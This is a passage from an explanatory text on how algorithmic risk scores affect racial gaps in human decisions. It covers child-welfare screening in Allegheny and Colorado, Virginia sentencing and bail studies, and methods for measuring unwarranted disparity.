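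The racial difference in influence disappeared in two other versions of Noti and Chen's experiment, where participants received advice only when it was likely, or certain, to improve their prediction. Participants followed this occasional advice much more closely, with an average influence of about 0.8, compared with 0.32 under Update. When people follow advice this closely, there is less room for race to affect how much they follow it. But the occasional advice also came with a warning that the participant's first guess was probably wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the scarcity of the advice or its wording caused these changes.

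### Choosing job applicants with biased advice

Hiring experiments can vary the applicant's race and the recommendation independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations across 1,526 hiring scenarios. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and signalled each candidate's race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) through names and membership of affinity groups. They simulated the AI recommendations, which they could set to favour one race or none.

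Participants with no advice or unbiased advice chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, whichever it was, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Nearly all of the final gap in such a case comes from the recommendations, so a split like the one for Allegheny would attribute little of it to racial differences in how people treated candidates with the same recommendation.

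Participants who were tested on their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates were 13% more likely to pick people who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Some people followed the biased advice even though they rated it as poor or unimportant, so a recruiter's statement that the software had little influence is weak evidence that its influence was small.

### Laypeople and professionals

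Online experiments are good at isolating a cause because the researcher decides who sees which advice and can collect tens of thousands of decisions on the same few hundred cases. Noti and Chen's participants, for example, made 54,800 predictions. These experiments can show that a pattern is possible, such as people reacting more strongly to unfavorable advice about Black defendants, and can test whether changing the display removes it.

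The size of an effect is harder to carry over from these experiments to real courts. Noti and Chen's participants spent about 22 minutes on 50 defendants, including the instructions and surveys, which is under half a minute each. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) puts a pretrial hearing at two to five minutes, which is also short but several times longer. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 for accuracy, and no one would blame them if a defendant they rated as safe committed a crime. If Albright is right that judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, these experiments leave out a motive that mattered in Kentucky.

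Professionals may also rely on a score less than laypeople do, and the caseworkers Wildeman studied seldom changed a decision because of one. Hotline staff know the families' histories and the callers' accounts, while Noti and Chen's participants had only seven facts about each defendant and so had good reason to rely on the algorithm. Such experiments therefore probably exaggerate pass-through at an agency where staff know more. They provide less evidence about whether professionals respond unequally, since experience could reduce prejudice or make professionals more confident in overriding the score.

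Molyneaux describes an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked judges from across the United States whether to incarcerate a hypothetical defendant. The judges were less likely to incarcerate a poor defendant than an affluent one when they had no risk score, and the pattern reversed when they had one. The experiment varied wealth instead of race, but the participants were judges, so inexperience with sentencing cannot explain the reversal.

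## Does giving people the tool narrow or widen the gap they had without it?

Before August 2016, Allegheny's hotline staff had no score to look at, and they already investigated Black children more often than white children. To find out whether the tool narrowed or widened that gap, researchers need a human-only baseline, meaning the gap that staff would have produced on the same reports without a label. Nobody can observe this, because staff decide each report only once. Researchers therefore use other reports that staff decided without the tool, either from the years before the agency introduced it or from a random group of families whose scores the researchers hid.

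### Before and after

If an agency introduces a tool on a known date, the simplest estimate of its effect on the gap is

change in gap = (r_B,after − r_W,after) − (r_B,before − r_W,before),

where r is each group's screen-in rate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In the re-run by Stapleton and colleagues, staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool, and 50.2% and 43.1% after it. The gap went from 7.8 points to 7.1, a change of −0.7.

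This calculation attributes to the tool any other change that affected the gap at the same time. It is valid only if, without the tool, the two groups' screen-in rates would have risen or fallen by the same number of points, an assumption called parallel trends. The assumption would fail if, for example, the county had begun training staff about racial bias in 2016, or if the opioid crisis had brought in more serious reports about white families. Because the county started using the tool for both groups on the same day, the method can estimate the difference between the tool's effects on the two groups but not its effect on the total number of investigations.

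Rittenhouse and colleagues applied the method to 79,725 GPS reports (the kind on which staff have discretion) from January 2010 to September 2019. They estimated

y = β0 × Black + β1 × After + β2 × (Black × After) + β3 × X + month + year + error.

y is 1 if staff screened the report in, Black is 1 if any child on the report is Black, and After is 1 if the report came in after the tool arrived. X stands for the allegations, the type of person who called, the children's number and ages, and any mention of drugs or alcohol. The month and year terms control for seasons and county-wide changes. β2 is the change in the gap.

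| Reports compared | Gap before | Change | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, nothing held equal | 10.9 points | −3.3 | 7.6 |
| Reports with similar allegations, callers and children | 8.5 | −2.8 | 5.7 |
| Similar reports with the same risk score (2013–2019) | 6.4 | −3.1 | 3.3 |
| Scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 | −6.0 | 3.2 |

The first three changes have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The risk score in the last two rows comes from the third version of the model. Staff saw that version only from July 2019, but the county had applied it to old reports, so the researchers can compare similar cases across the whole period.

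The gap narrowed almost entirely because staff investigated a smaller share of reports involving Black children. Without controls, that share fell by 4.0 percentage points after the tool arrived, and the share for white children fell by 0.7.

### What a default does to the gap

The gap narrowed most among the reports with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate and staff screened in more reports than before. A default can narrow the gap without changing anyone's attitudes.

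| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High label, screened in before the default | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| High label, screened in after it | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Low label, screened in throughout | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| All reports, before | 55% | 39.5% | 15.5 points |
| All reports, after | 62.5% | 47% | 15.5 points |

In this example, the default turns half of the high-label reports that staff would have screened out into investigations. This halves the gap among high-label reports, because staff would have screened out a larger share of group B's. The overall gap stays the same, because a larger share of group A's reports have the high label, so the default adds investigations for the same share of each group's reports. Such a default narrows the overall gap only if high-label reports that staff would have screened out make up a larger share of group B's reports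 than of group A's.

The default probably does not explain the whole 3.3-point fall. Staff investigated a larger share of the highest-scoring Black reports but a smaller share of Black reports overall, so they must have investigated a smaller share of the lower-scoring ones, unless the mix of reports changed. The estimated effect on the gap was negative in all three score ranges the researchers examined.

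### How much weight the Allegheny estimate can bear

In the yearly estimates, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, but the reduction lasted among people with scores of 18 to 20. The default may have kept working while the effect of seeing a score wore off, though yearly estimates can't confirm that.

The drop is also hard to date. The yearly series counts 2016 as the first year with the tool, although the county launched it in August. The quarterly estimates are noisy, and the gap was already smaller than usual in the last full quarter before launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady trend in the earlier quarters, which supports the parallel trends assumption. They also point out that a rival explanation would have to account for why the effect is concentrated among the highest scores.

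The county relaxed its rule on visits to young children when it introduced the tool, although the researchers know of no change in the screening process at that time other than the tool. Reports involving Black children list more young children, so the new rule could have affected the two groups differently. The regression adjusts for children's ages, but it assumes that age influenced decisions in the same way before and after August 2016, and the new rule may have changed that influence.

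The paper discloses that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and both have interests in a data-consulting company. In an analysis that the county gave to the Associated Press in 2022, the developers found no significant effect on the disparity, which makes it harder to argue that they were bound to report a success. That analysis also shows that the estimated effect depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison.

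### Why the child-level data show a smaller change

In the Carnegie Mellon re-run, the gap falls by 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 in the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The control variables in that study do not explain the smaller fall, since the result is also 3.3 without them. The exclusions do not explain it either, because both teams dropped families with active cases and reports from truancy courts. Three other differences between the analyses probably matter.

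The first difference is that the re-run counts children and Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports. Larger families are more likely to be investigated, with an average of 2.41 children on screened-in reports and 2.27 on all reports. Counting children would therefore raise the 44.4% screen-in rate in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data to about 47%, which is the re-run's rate for Black and white children together. Families with both Black and white children matter more for the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues count the whole report as Black, while the re-run puts each child in their own group, so one decision about such a family raises or lowers both groups' rates equally and pulls the gap towards zero.

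The two baselines also cover different years. The re-run's data begin in January 2015, so its baseline covers at most 19 months, seven of them in 2016, when the gap was already low according to the yearly estimates. Rittenhouse and colleagues' baseline covers six and a half years, most of them before the amended state law changed which reports came in. A long baseline is less sensitive to one unusual quarter, but more likely to include reports that differ from the later ones.

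Chance could account for some of the rest. Stapleton and colleagues give no margin of error for the change, but we can estimate one. Their post-tool data have about 33,000 entries for Black and white children, which is roughly 14,500 reports at 2.27 children each. If the earlier period had about as many reports, the standard error of the change would be around 1.2 points, and the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1.6.

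The child-level estimate also depends on how the data are cleaned. In Cheng and colleagues' first data set, the gap fell by 2.3 points, from 11.3 before the tool to 9.0 after it. The gap narrows in all three estimates, by between almost nothing and about 3 points.

### Home removals

A smaller racial gap in investigations matters more if the gap also shrinks in the later, graver decision to take a child from home. Before the tool, a court was 3.7 percentage points more likely to remove a child within three months if the report involved a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.9 points. This does not mean that courts removed fewer children overall.

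The tool can affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates, and this allows a second test. Staff investigate every CPS report whatever its score, so any change in the removal gap among those reports must have some other cause. The researchers therefore calculated

(change in the gap among GPS reports) − (change in the gap among CPS reports).

If investigators or judges had become more even-handed for unrelated reasons, the gap among CPS reports would have shifted too, and subtracting that shift would have removed it from the estimate. The CPS gap moved by only about 0.1 of a point, and the estimated effect of the tool was 1.7 points. The standard error was 0.9, so the effect could be anywhere from zero to 3.5 points. This test used 55,134 reports because the county had expunged CPS records from before 2015.

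A narrower gap could harm children if staff achieved it by ignoring some who were in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how often a court removed a child within six months of staff screening out a report. This happened in 3.0% of reports involving Black children before the tool and 2.7% after, and in 1.5% and 1.2% of reports involving only white children. The researchers interpret the larger proportional fall for white families, 22% against 11%, as a sign that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to those investigated. Both falls are about 0.3 percentage points, so this interpretation depends on measuring the change proportionally.

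The share of reports that led to an investigation substantiating no allegation also fell, from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for other children. Among the highest scores, however, more investigations ended without a removal, as expected from a default that sends more families for investigation. Whether that is harmful depends on whether those families got help or only scrutiny. Rittenhouse and colleagues also find that the gap narrowed between Black and other children in equal danger, though measuring this requires further assumptions about the missing outcomes.

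### Hiding the score at random

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends. If an agency randomly chooses which families' scores to show and which to hide, both groups face the same laws, staff and news in the same month. Any difference between the two groups' racial gaps, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the tool.

*Better Together?* (February 2026 version) reports such a trial, which the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. A team member looked up every report in the tool, which showed a score from 1 to 20 for only one group of families. As in Allegheny, the score predicted removal from home within two years, but the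 county set no default decision based on it. Teams wrote the score in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see it.

In Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomised households instead of reports, so that a family reported again would keep its original status. In another agency, Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned a similar tool by team and day, so a family reported several times could move in and out of the treated group. The Colorado tool's developers, who ran the random assignment, accidentally overwrote some families' status, and Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children as a result. Another 80 children switched from the group without scores to the group with them.

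Without the tool, teams were 20.1 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With it, the gap was 13.0 points smaller, but the standard error of that change is 10.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 34-point decrease to an 8-point increase.

The clearer result appears among children whose scores were in the lower half. The trial's main regression implies these rates of investigation:

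| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower half of scores** | | |
| Black children | 69% | 32% |
| Other children | 27% | 30% |
| Gap | 42.6 points | 2.4 points |
| **Upper half of scores** | | |
| Black children | 43% | 41% |
| Other children | 31% | 31% |
| Gap | 11.2 points | 10.9 points |

When teams could see that a Black child had a low score, they investigated at almost the same rate as for anyone else. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score replaced a stereotype with a better reference point. The gap did not change for high-scoring children, whereas in Allegheny it narrowed most among the highest scores. This difference fits the design of the two tools, because Colorado's, unlike Allegheny's, had no default that pushed high-scoring families of all races into an investigation.

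The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest of the groups behind these percentages had 23. One child moves a rate in such a group by more than four points, and siblings move it together. The 40-point fall in the gap for low-scoring children has a standard error of 17.8, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 75 points. It also depends on how the researchers record race, which was missing for 29% of children. When they added race from hospital records, the estimated fall was 22 points and no longer statistically significant. The version of the test that they had registered in advance, which uses the full 1–20 scale instead of two halves, was not significant either. (The paper's text puts the gap without the tool at 60 points, but its regression table gives 42.6.)

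Showing teams the scores did not seem to harm children. Among all children whose scores teams could see, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, and an index of harm based on six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills detected no rise in harm among low-scoring Black children when investigations of them fell, but the group was small enough that they could have missed one.

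Seeing a score did not make the teams more likely to investigate children with high scores. They investigated nearly the same share of children at every score, with or without the tool. In the terms used for Allegheny, pass-through was close to zero, so splitting the final gap would attribute almost none of it to the scores. The tool still seems to have changed decisions. The teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new or urgent about a report. A before-and-after or randomised comparison can detect an effect of this kind, which splitting the gap between labels and discretion would miss.

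### People alone, people with the tool, and the tool alone

The Colorado trial also allows a comparison of all three regimes on similar families. For the tool alone, Grimon and Mills took the children whose scores were hidden from the teams, ranked them by score, and counted the top 30% as investigated, because teams had investigated 30%. Matching the teams' rate avoids the problem in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, which selected many more families for investigation than staff did.

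The gap between Black children and others was about 20 points when people decided alone and, by the estimate above, about 7 points when people used the tool. The paper shows the gap for the tool alone only in a chart, where it is further from zero than the gap for people using the tool. The chart shows the same pattern for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the racial comparison again depends on 170 Black children.

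The results for Hispanic and low-income families are based on more children (816 and 2,977). Teams without the tool investigated Hispanic children at about the same rate as others with the same score (a difference of −1.3 points, with a standard error of 3.7), and low-income children at a slightly higher rate (4.9 points, with a standard error of 3.2). Following the tool alone would have meant investigating significantly more children from both groups than the teams did. For these families, an automated rule would have created a gap that was absent when people made the decisions, with or without the score.

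The calculation needs no outcome data, because the gap in investigations depends only on who has which score. It does assume that an automated hotline would choose the top 30%. State law would not allow that rule, because it requires staff to investigate some allegations and bars them from investigating others, whatever the score.

Comparing the safety of children under the three regimes is harder. Where the teams and the rule agreed, Grimon and Mills could use the child's real hospital record. Where the teams investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed in the rule's favour that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation. Where the rule would have investigated and the teams did not, they tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation. Even with the assumption in the rule's favour, the tool alone did no better than people with the tool at realistic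 values of that benefit, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Evidence from the courts

Virginia offers a longer record with less encouraging results. In the early 2000s its courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after the change. (The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published a later version in 2024.)

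Judges responded to the score. Defendants just below the cut-off, whom the tool recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the tool less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial gaps statewide, although Black defendants had substantially higher scores. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Racial gaps widened in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because of the difference in scores and partly because judges more often gave lenient sentences to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

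The results for age are easier to interpret. Young defendants score high because age predicts reoffending well, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. Judges thus reduced the tool's potential effect by about three quarters.

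A simple model fits that pattern. If people move a fraction λ of the way from their own decision to the tool's, then

gap with the tool = (1 − λ) × human-only gap + λ × gap of the tool alone.

In this model, a tool narrows the gap only if its labels alone would produce a smaller gap than people deciding without it. The Allegheny results don't fit the model. In the re-run data, the human-only gap was 7.8 points and the labels alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 points, so any positive λ should have widened the gap, but it stayed level or narrowed. The tool must have affected decisions in some way besides pulling them towards its labels, such as by changing how staff read the families' records or how supervisors checked the staff's work.

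The two places also differ in how hard it is to depart from the tool. In Allegheny, a supervisor must approve any decision to screen out a report that falls under the high-risk protocol. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for ignoring them. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for a tool without a default. But a default can also widen the racial gap, as Kentucky's bail recommendation did when judges in whiter counties followed it more.

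Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Randomisation gives the trial a cleaner baseline than Virginia's, but Grimon and Mills note that it evaluated only one judge. Most of the difference in Kentucky arose between judges, and a trial with one judge cannot detect that kind of effect.

### How a fairer-looking algorithm can leave a wider gap

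Developers often try to make a tool fair by leaving out race or sex. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why this can make decisions less fair when the person making them is biased.

In one model, a decision-maker estimates a quantity, such as risk, for people who look alike except for which of two groups they belong to. The decision-maker wants to be accurate but starts with a mistaken belief about how much the groups differ. Suppose the true average risk is 57.5 in group 1 and 52.5 in group 0, a gap of 5, but the decision-maker believes the averages are 60 and 40, a gap of 20.

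A tool trained on 40 past cases, 20 from each group, can report one of two things. A group-blind tool gives the average of all 40 cases, which is 55 for everybody. A group-aware tool gives each group's own average. The decision-maker combines the tool's figure with the earlier belief and gives the belief a weight of

σ² / (σ² + (n/2) × τ²),

where σ is the spread of individuals around their group's average, n is the number of past cases, and τ measures how unsure the decision-maker is. With σ = 20, n = 40 and τ = 10, the belief gets a weight of one sixth and the tool's figure five sixths.

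| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| Decision-maker without a tool | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Group-blind tool alone | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Decision-maker with the group-blind tool | 64.2 | 44.2 | 20 |
| Group-aware tool alone | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| Decision-maker with the group-aware tool | 57.9 | 50.4 | 7.5 |

The decision-maker learns from the group-blind tool that people are riskier on average than expected, 55 instead of 50, and raises both estimates by the same 4.2 points. That average contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the mistaken gap stays at 20. The decision-maker learns from the group-aware tool that the groups are closer together than expected, and the gap shrinks to 7.5.

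If an agency replaced the group-aware tool with the group-blind one, the tool's gap would fall from 5 to 0, but the gap in decisions would rise from 7.5 to 20. An auditor who looked only at the tool would miss that increase. The decisions would also become less accurate, because the estimate for group 0 would be 8.3 points too low instead of 2.1.

In this example the group-blind tool leaves the gap as wide as it was with no tool. It can widen the gap if the decision-maker is surer about one group than the other, because the same information changes a less certain belief more. Suppose that τ is 14 for group 1 and 7 for group 0. After seeing the average of 55, the decision-maker raises the estimate for group 1 by about 6.9 points and for group 0 by only 1.7, and the gap grows from 20 to about 25. Similarly, seeing the algorithm's estimate raised the predictions of Green and Chen's online participants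 more for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The argument holds only if the decision-maker's bias is a factual mistake that data can correct. Someone who dislikes a group, or whose belief is fixed, will not respond to better averages. The past cases must also be accurate. If earlier caseworkers removed Black children too readily, a race-aware model trained on those removals would pass the distortion on to the next caseworker as fact. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other reasons to keep characteristics such as race out of a model.

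Allegheny's and Colorado's tools both leave out race, so the basic version of the model predicts that the racial gap between families with the same score would persist. Instead, the gap fell by about half in Allegheny and almost vanished among Colorado's low-scoring children, if the trial's small sample can be trusted. The model covers only tools that inform decisions, so Allegheny's use of a default may explain part of the discrepancy.

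Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well people had done on a mathematics test. They saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some averages combined men and women, and others were separate for each sex. Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Among participants who saw separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

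Preliminary results in the paper's September 2023 version suggest that participants misjudged how education and age relate to test scores for each sex, rather than underrating women with a given profile. Because fewer of the women had a four-year degree, this mistake lowered participants' estimate for women as a group. When the researchers compared men and women of the same age and education, participants rated the two about equally when given combined averages and rated women higher when given separate ones.

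## When is a gap inside the same label evidence of bias?

In the first 21 months of Allegheny's tool, staff investigated Black children more often than white children with the same label. This difference accounted for about 4 points of the 9-point final gap. Those 4 points could overstate staff bias, because staff hear things about a family that the score leaves out. They could also understate the unfairness of the whole process, because earlier decisions may have biased the labels. To find out, researchers would have to compare children who faced the same danger, but for some children nobody ever finds out what the danger was.

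### Facts the score lacks

Suppose a hotline gets 100 reports about group A and 100 about group B, all labeled medium risk. Callers describe an immediate danger in 40 of A's reports and 20 of B's. The callers are right, but the model has no access to what they say. The screener investigates 80% of the reports that describe a danger and 20% of the rest, regardless of group, which makes 44 investigations for A and 32 for B. The investigation rates differ by 12 percentage points even though the labels are the same and the screener treats equally endangered children identically.

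Omitted-variable bias arises when a comparison leaves out something that influenced the decision and is more common in one group. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of a loan officer who considers payment history that is missing from the researcher's data. They think the problem affects most studies, because researchers can rarely record everything a decision-maker saw.

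An omitted variable can also hide bias. If the screener investigated all 20 of group B's dangerous reports and 30% of the other 80, group B would also have 44 investigations. The gap within the label would be zero, even though the screener was harsher on group B for both kinds of report.

### Bias already in the label

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 children in each group are in danger. The tool labels a family "high" whenever its file contains a jail record, which has nothing to do with the danger. Of every 100 families, 60 in A and 30 in B have such a record. Staff investigate 70% of high-label families and 30% of the others, regardless of group, so there is no gap within either label. Overall, though, they investigate 54 families from A and 42 from B, a 12-point gap between groups whose children are equally likely to be in danger.

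Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. It arises when a researcher holds constant the factor through which the disparity arises. In the Griggs case, that would mean comparing only workers with the same schooling. Lenders once refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, and comparing applicants within each neighbourhood would have missed the discrimination.

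Adding more control variables reduces the first bias but can increase the second. Jung and colleagues propose a compromise they call risk-adjusted regression. The researcher uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk of the outcome the decision is meant to prevent. They then compare the groups' decision rates while holding only that risk constant, so a jail record counts only as far as it predicts danger. Finally, they calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both the decision and the outcome to overturn the result.

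They tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gap was much larger than in a regression that controlled for everything in the officers' records, and it remained under fairly strong assumptions about missing information.

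Holding Allegheny's score constant is similar to this method, except that the score predicts removals instead of danger and leaves out race. Jung and colleagues include characteristics such as race and sex in their risk estimates because estimates without them can misstate a group's risk. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates the risk of releasing women.

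### Different spreads of risk

Two groups can also have different mixes of risk under the same label. In the earlier example of high-risk children who scored 18, 19 or 20, most of group A scored 20 and most of group B scored 18. If staff investigate 70% of children who score 18, 80% of those who score 19 and 90% of those who score 20, they will investigate 84% of group A and 76% of group B, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of scores.

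Some researchers therefore ignore decision rates and look at how the decisions turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, known as the outcome test. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black applicants they approve should repay their loans more often than the white applicants they approve.

Jung and colleagues give an example in which the test is misleading. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank approves everyone with at least a 90% chance. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%, so the test would indicate discrimination even though the bank used one standard for everybody. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because bias affects the people near the cut-off, but the test averages over everyone above it.

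The test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose half the children in group A have a 20% risk of harm and half have 60%, while half of group B have 20% and half have 40%. If staff investigated all of group A but only the riskier half of group B, they would find harm in 40% of investigated cases in both groups. The test would show no bias, even though staff investigated the children with a 20% risk only in group A.

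In Allegheny, an outcome test would suggest bias against white families. The rates Rittenhouse and colleagues publish imply that, before the tool, staff investigated about 51% of reports involving Black children and 40% of other reports. Investigators substantiated at least one allegation in roughly half of the investigations involving Black children and 45% of the others. Staff may have needed more evidence before they would investigate a Black family. But the difference could also arise if staff applied a single standard to groups with different spreads of risk, or if investigators substantiated allegations more readily when the family was Black.

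### The outcome nobody sees

A better test would compare how often staff investigated Black and white children who would be harmed if they stayed at home, and then do the same for children who would be safe. Researchers can't sort children this way directly, because once a court has removed a child, no one learns whether the home would have been safe. The children who stayed at home are a poor substitute for those removed, since officials left them there partly because they seemed to be in less danger.

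Fewer outcomes are missing for this question than for whether an investigation would have helped. Researchers can observe what happens at home to every child who stays there, with or without an investigation, so outcomes are missing only for the few children who are removed. But using these outcomes assumes that an investigation doesn't itself make a home safer or more dangerous.

### Comparing people with the same potential outcome

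Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, developed a way around the missing outcomes for bail judges, and later researchers adapted it to child protection. In the hotline's terms, let Y* be 1 if a child would be maltreated when left at home and 0 if not. As before, D is 1 if staff investigate, and G is the group. The gap among endangered children is

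gap₁ = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y* = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = W, Y* = 1),

and gap₀ is the same difference among children with Y* = 0. If m is the share of all reported children with Y* = 1, then

unwarranted disparity = m × gap₁ + (1 − m) × gap₀.

The next step is to find out how much of this is really missing. Staff screen some children out, and researchers can see what happens to them at home. For group g, therefore,

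P(D = 1 | G = g, Y* = 1) = 1 − (share of g screened out and later maltreated) / m_g,

where m_g is the share of the whole group that would be maltreated at home. For safe children, the calculation uses the share screened out and not maltreated, divided by 1 − m_g. The only unknown is m_g, which is a single number for each group.

| Per 1,000 reports (invented figures) | Black children | White children |
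|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 400 | 450 |
| Screened out and later maltreated | 40 | 54 |
| Would be maltreated at home (m_g × 1,000) | 130 | 140 |
| Endangered children investigated | 90 of 130 (69.2%) | 86 of 140 (61.4%) |
| Safe children investigated | 510 of 870 (58.6%) | 464 of 860 (54.0%) |

The gap is 7.8 points among endangered children and 4.7 among safe ones, and the weighted average is 5.1 points. If the true number of endangered Black children were 160 instead of 130, the average would be 4.7 points. An error in m_g can therefore have little effect on the average, even when it changes the gap among endangered children a lot.

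Researchers estimate m_g by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. If a court assigns cases at random, a judge who released every defendant would see a typical mix of defendants, and their misconduct rate would be m_g. No judge releases everyone, but some come close. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants of one race see misconduct in 20%, 23% and 26% of those they release, extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 29%. The researcher repeats this for the other race and puts both estimates into the formulas.

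The method requires that assignment is close to random, that decision-makers affect later misconduct only through the decision being studied, and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient person in the data. It allows judges to rank defendants differently, so one judge may worry most about drug cases and another about violence.

Researchers can still set limits on m_g when assignment isn't random. The value of m_g is lowest if none of the removed children would have been maltreated at home, and highest if all of them would have been. These limits differ by the share of children removed, so they are close together when removals are rare. They would be much less useful in a court that detains a third of defendants.

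### Bail decisions in New York City

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to New York City, starting from 1,458,056 arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges saw the defendant's record and a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist. They released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total. Differences in that potential accounted for the other 2.6 points.

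When the researchers also held the type of crime and criminal history constant, the disparity shrank from 4.2 points to 3.5. This more controlled comparison leaves out the disparity that passes through the criminal record. About 87% of judges showed some disparity in their decisions, and the disparity was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants.

The researchers also simulated quotas meant to remove the disparity by setting each judge's release rates by race. Quotas based on the raw 6.8-point gap would create a small disparity against white defendants, but using the corrected estimates could almost eliminate the disparity.

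### One rule for everyone can leave a gap

Unwarranted disparity isn't a direct measure of prejudice, because it can arise even when staff apply the same risk threshold to both groups. Suppose staff know every child's exact risk and investigate anyone with a risk of 30% or more. In group A, 50 children out of 100 have a 40% risk and 50 have a 10% risk. In group B, 20 out of 100 have a 40% risk and 80 have a 10% risk. Staff investigate 30 of the 75 children in A who would be safe at home (40%) and 12 of the 84 in B (14%). They investigate 80% of the endangered children in A and 50% in B, a gap of 30 points. The unwarranted disparity is almost 27 points.

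Jung and colleagues' method would find no disparity here, because staff treat every child with a 40% risk alike. It compares people who have the same risk given what anyone could know at the time, whereas Arnold and colleagues compare people who have the same eventual outcome. Under Arnold and colleagues' method, a disparity can therefore arise because the available information predicts outcomes imperfectly and points to one group more often. They argue that this fits the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects and does not require intent to discriminate.

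In a related result for bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that using one risk cut-off for everybody best balances public safety against the cost of detention. To detain an equal share of the harmless defendants in each group, a court will generally need a different cut-off for each race. A judge could therefore apply a single standard accurately and still produce an unwarranted disparity. From further modelling, Arnold and colleagues attribute part of the disparity in New York to racial bias and part to judges' use of race as a clue to risk (statistical discrimination).

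### Screeners and investigators in Michigan

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to two decisions in a row. Michigan's state hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators in rotation. Neither procedure considers the family, so assignment is close to random for calls on the same shift, or for cases from the same ZIP code and year. The researchers excluded sexual-abuse cases, which usually go to experienced investigators, and repeat reports, which often return to the previous investigator. The remaining data cover 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators.

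The researchers counted a child as having potential for maltreatment if, with the child left at home, the agency would investigate the family again within six months. They estimated that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children had this potential. Many screeners had almost no calls that ended in foster care, so the researchers had to extend the trend only slightly.

| | Black–white gap, equal potential | Relative to the average rate |
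|---|---|---|
| Screeners send the call for investigation | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Investigators place the child in foster care | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Calls that end in foster care | 1.1 points | 55% |

The 55% figure from Michigan mentioned earlier is the 1.1 points in the last row divided by the 2.0% of all calls that end in placement. A regression with ordinary controls would have understated both the screeners' gap, at 3.7 points, and the investigators', at 1.0.

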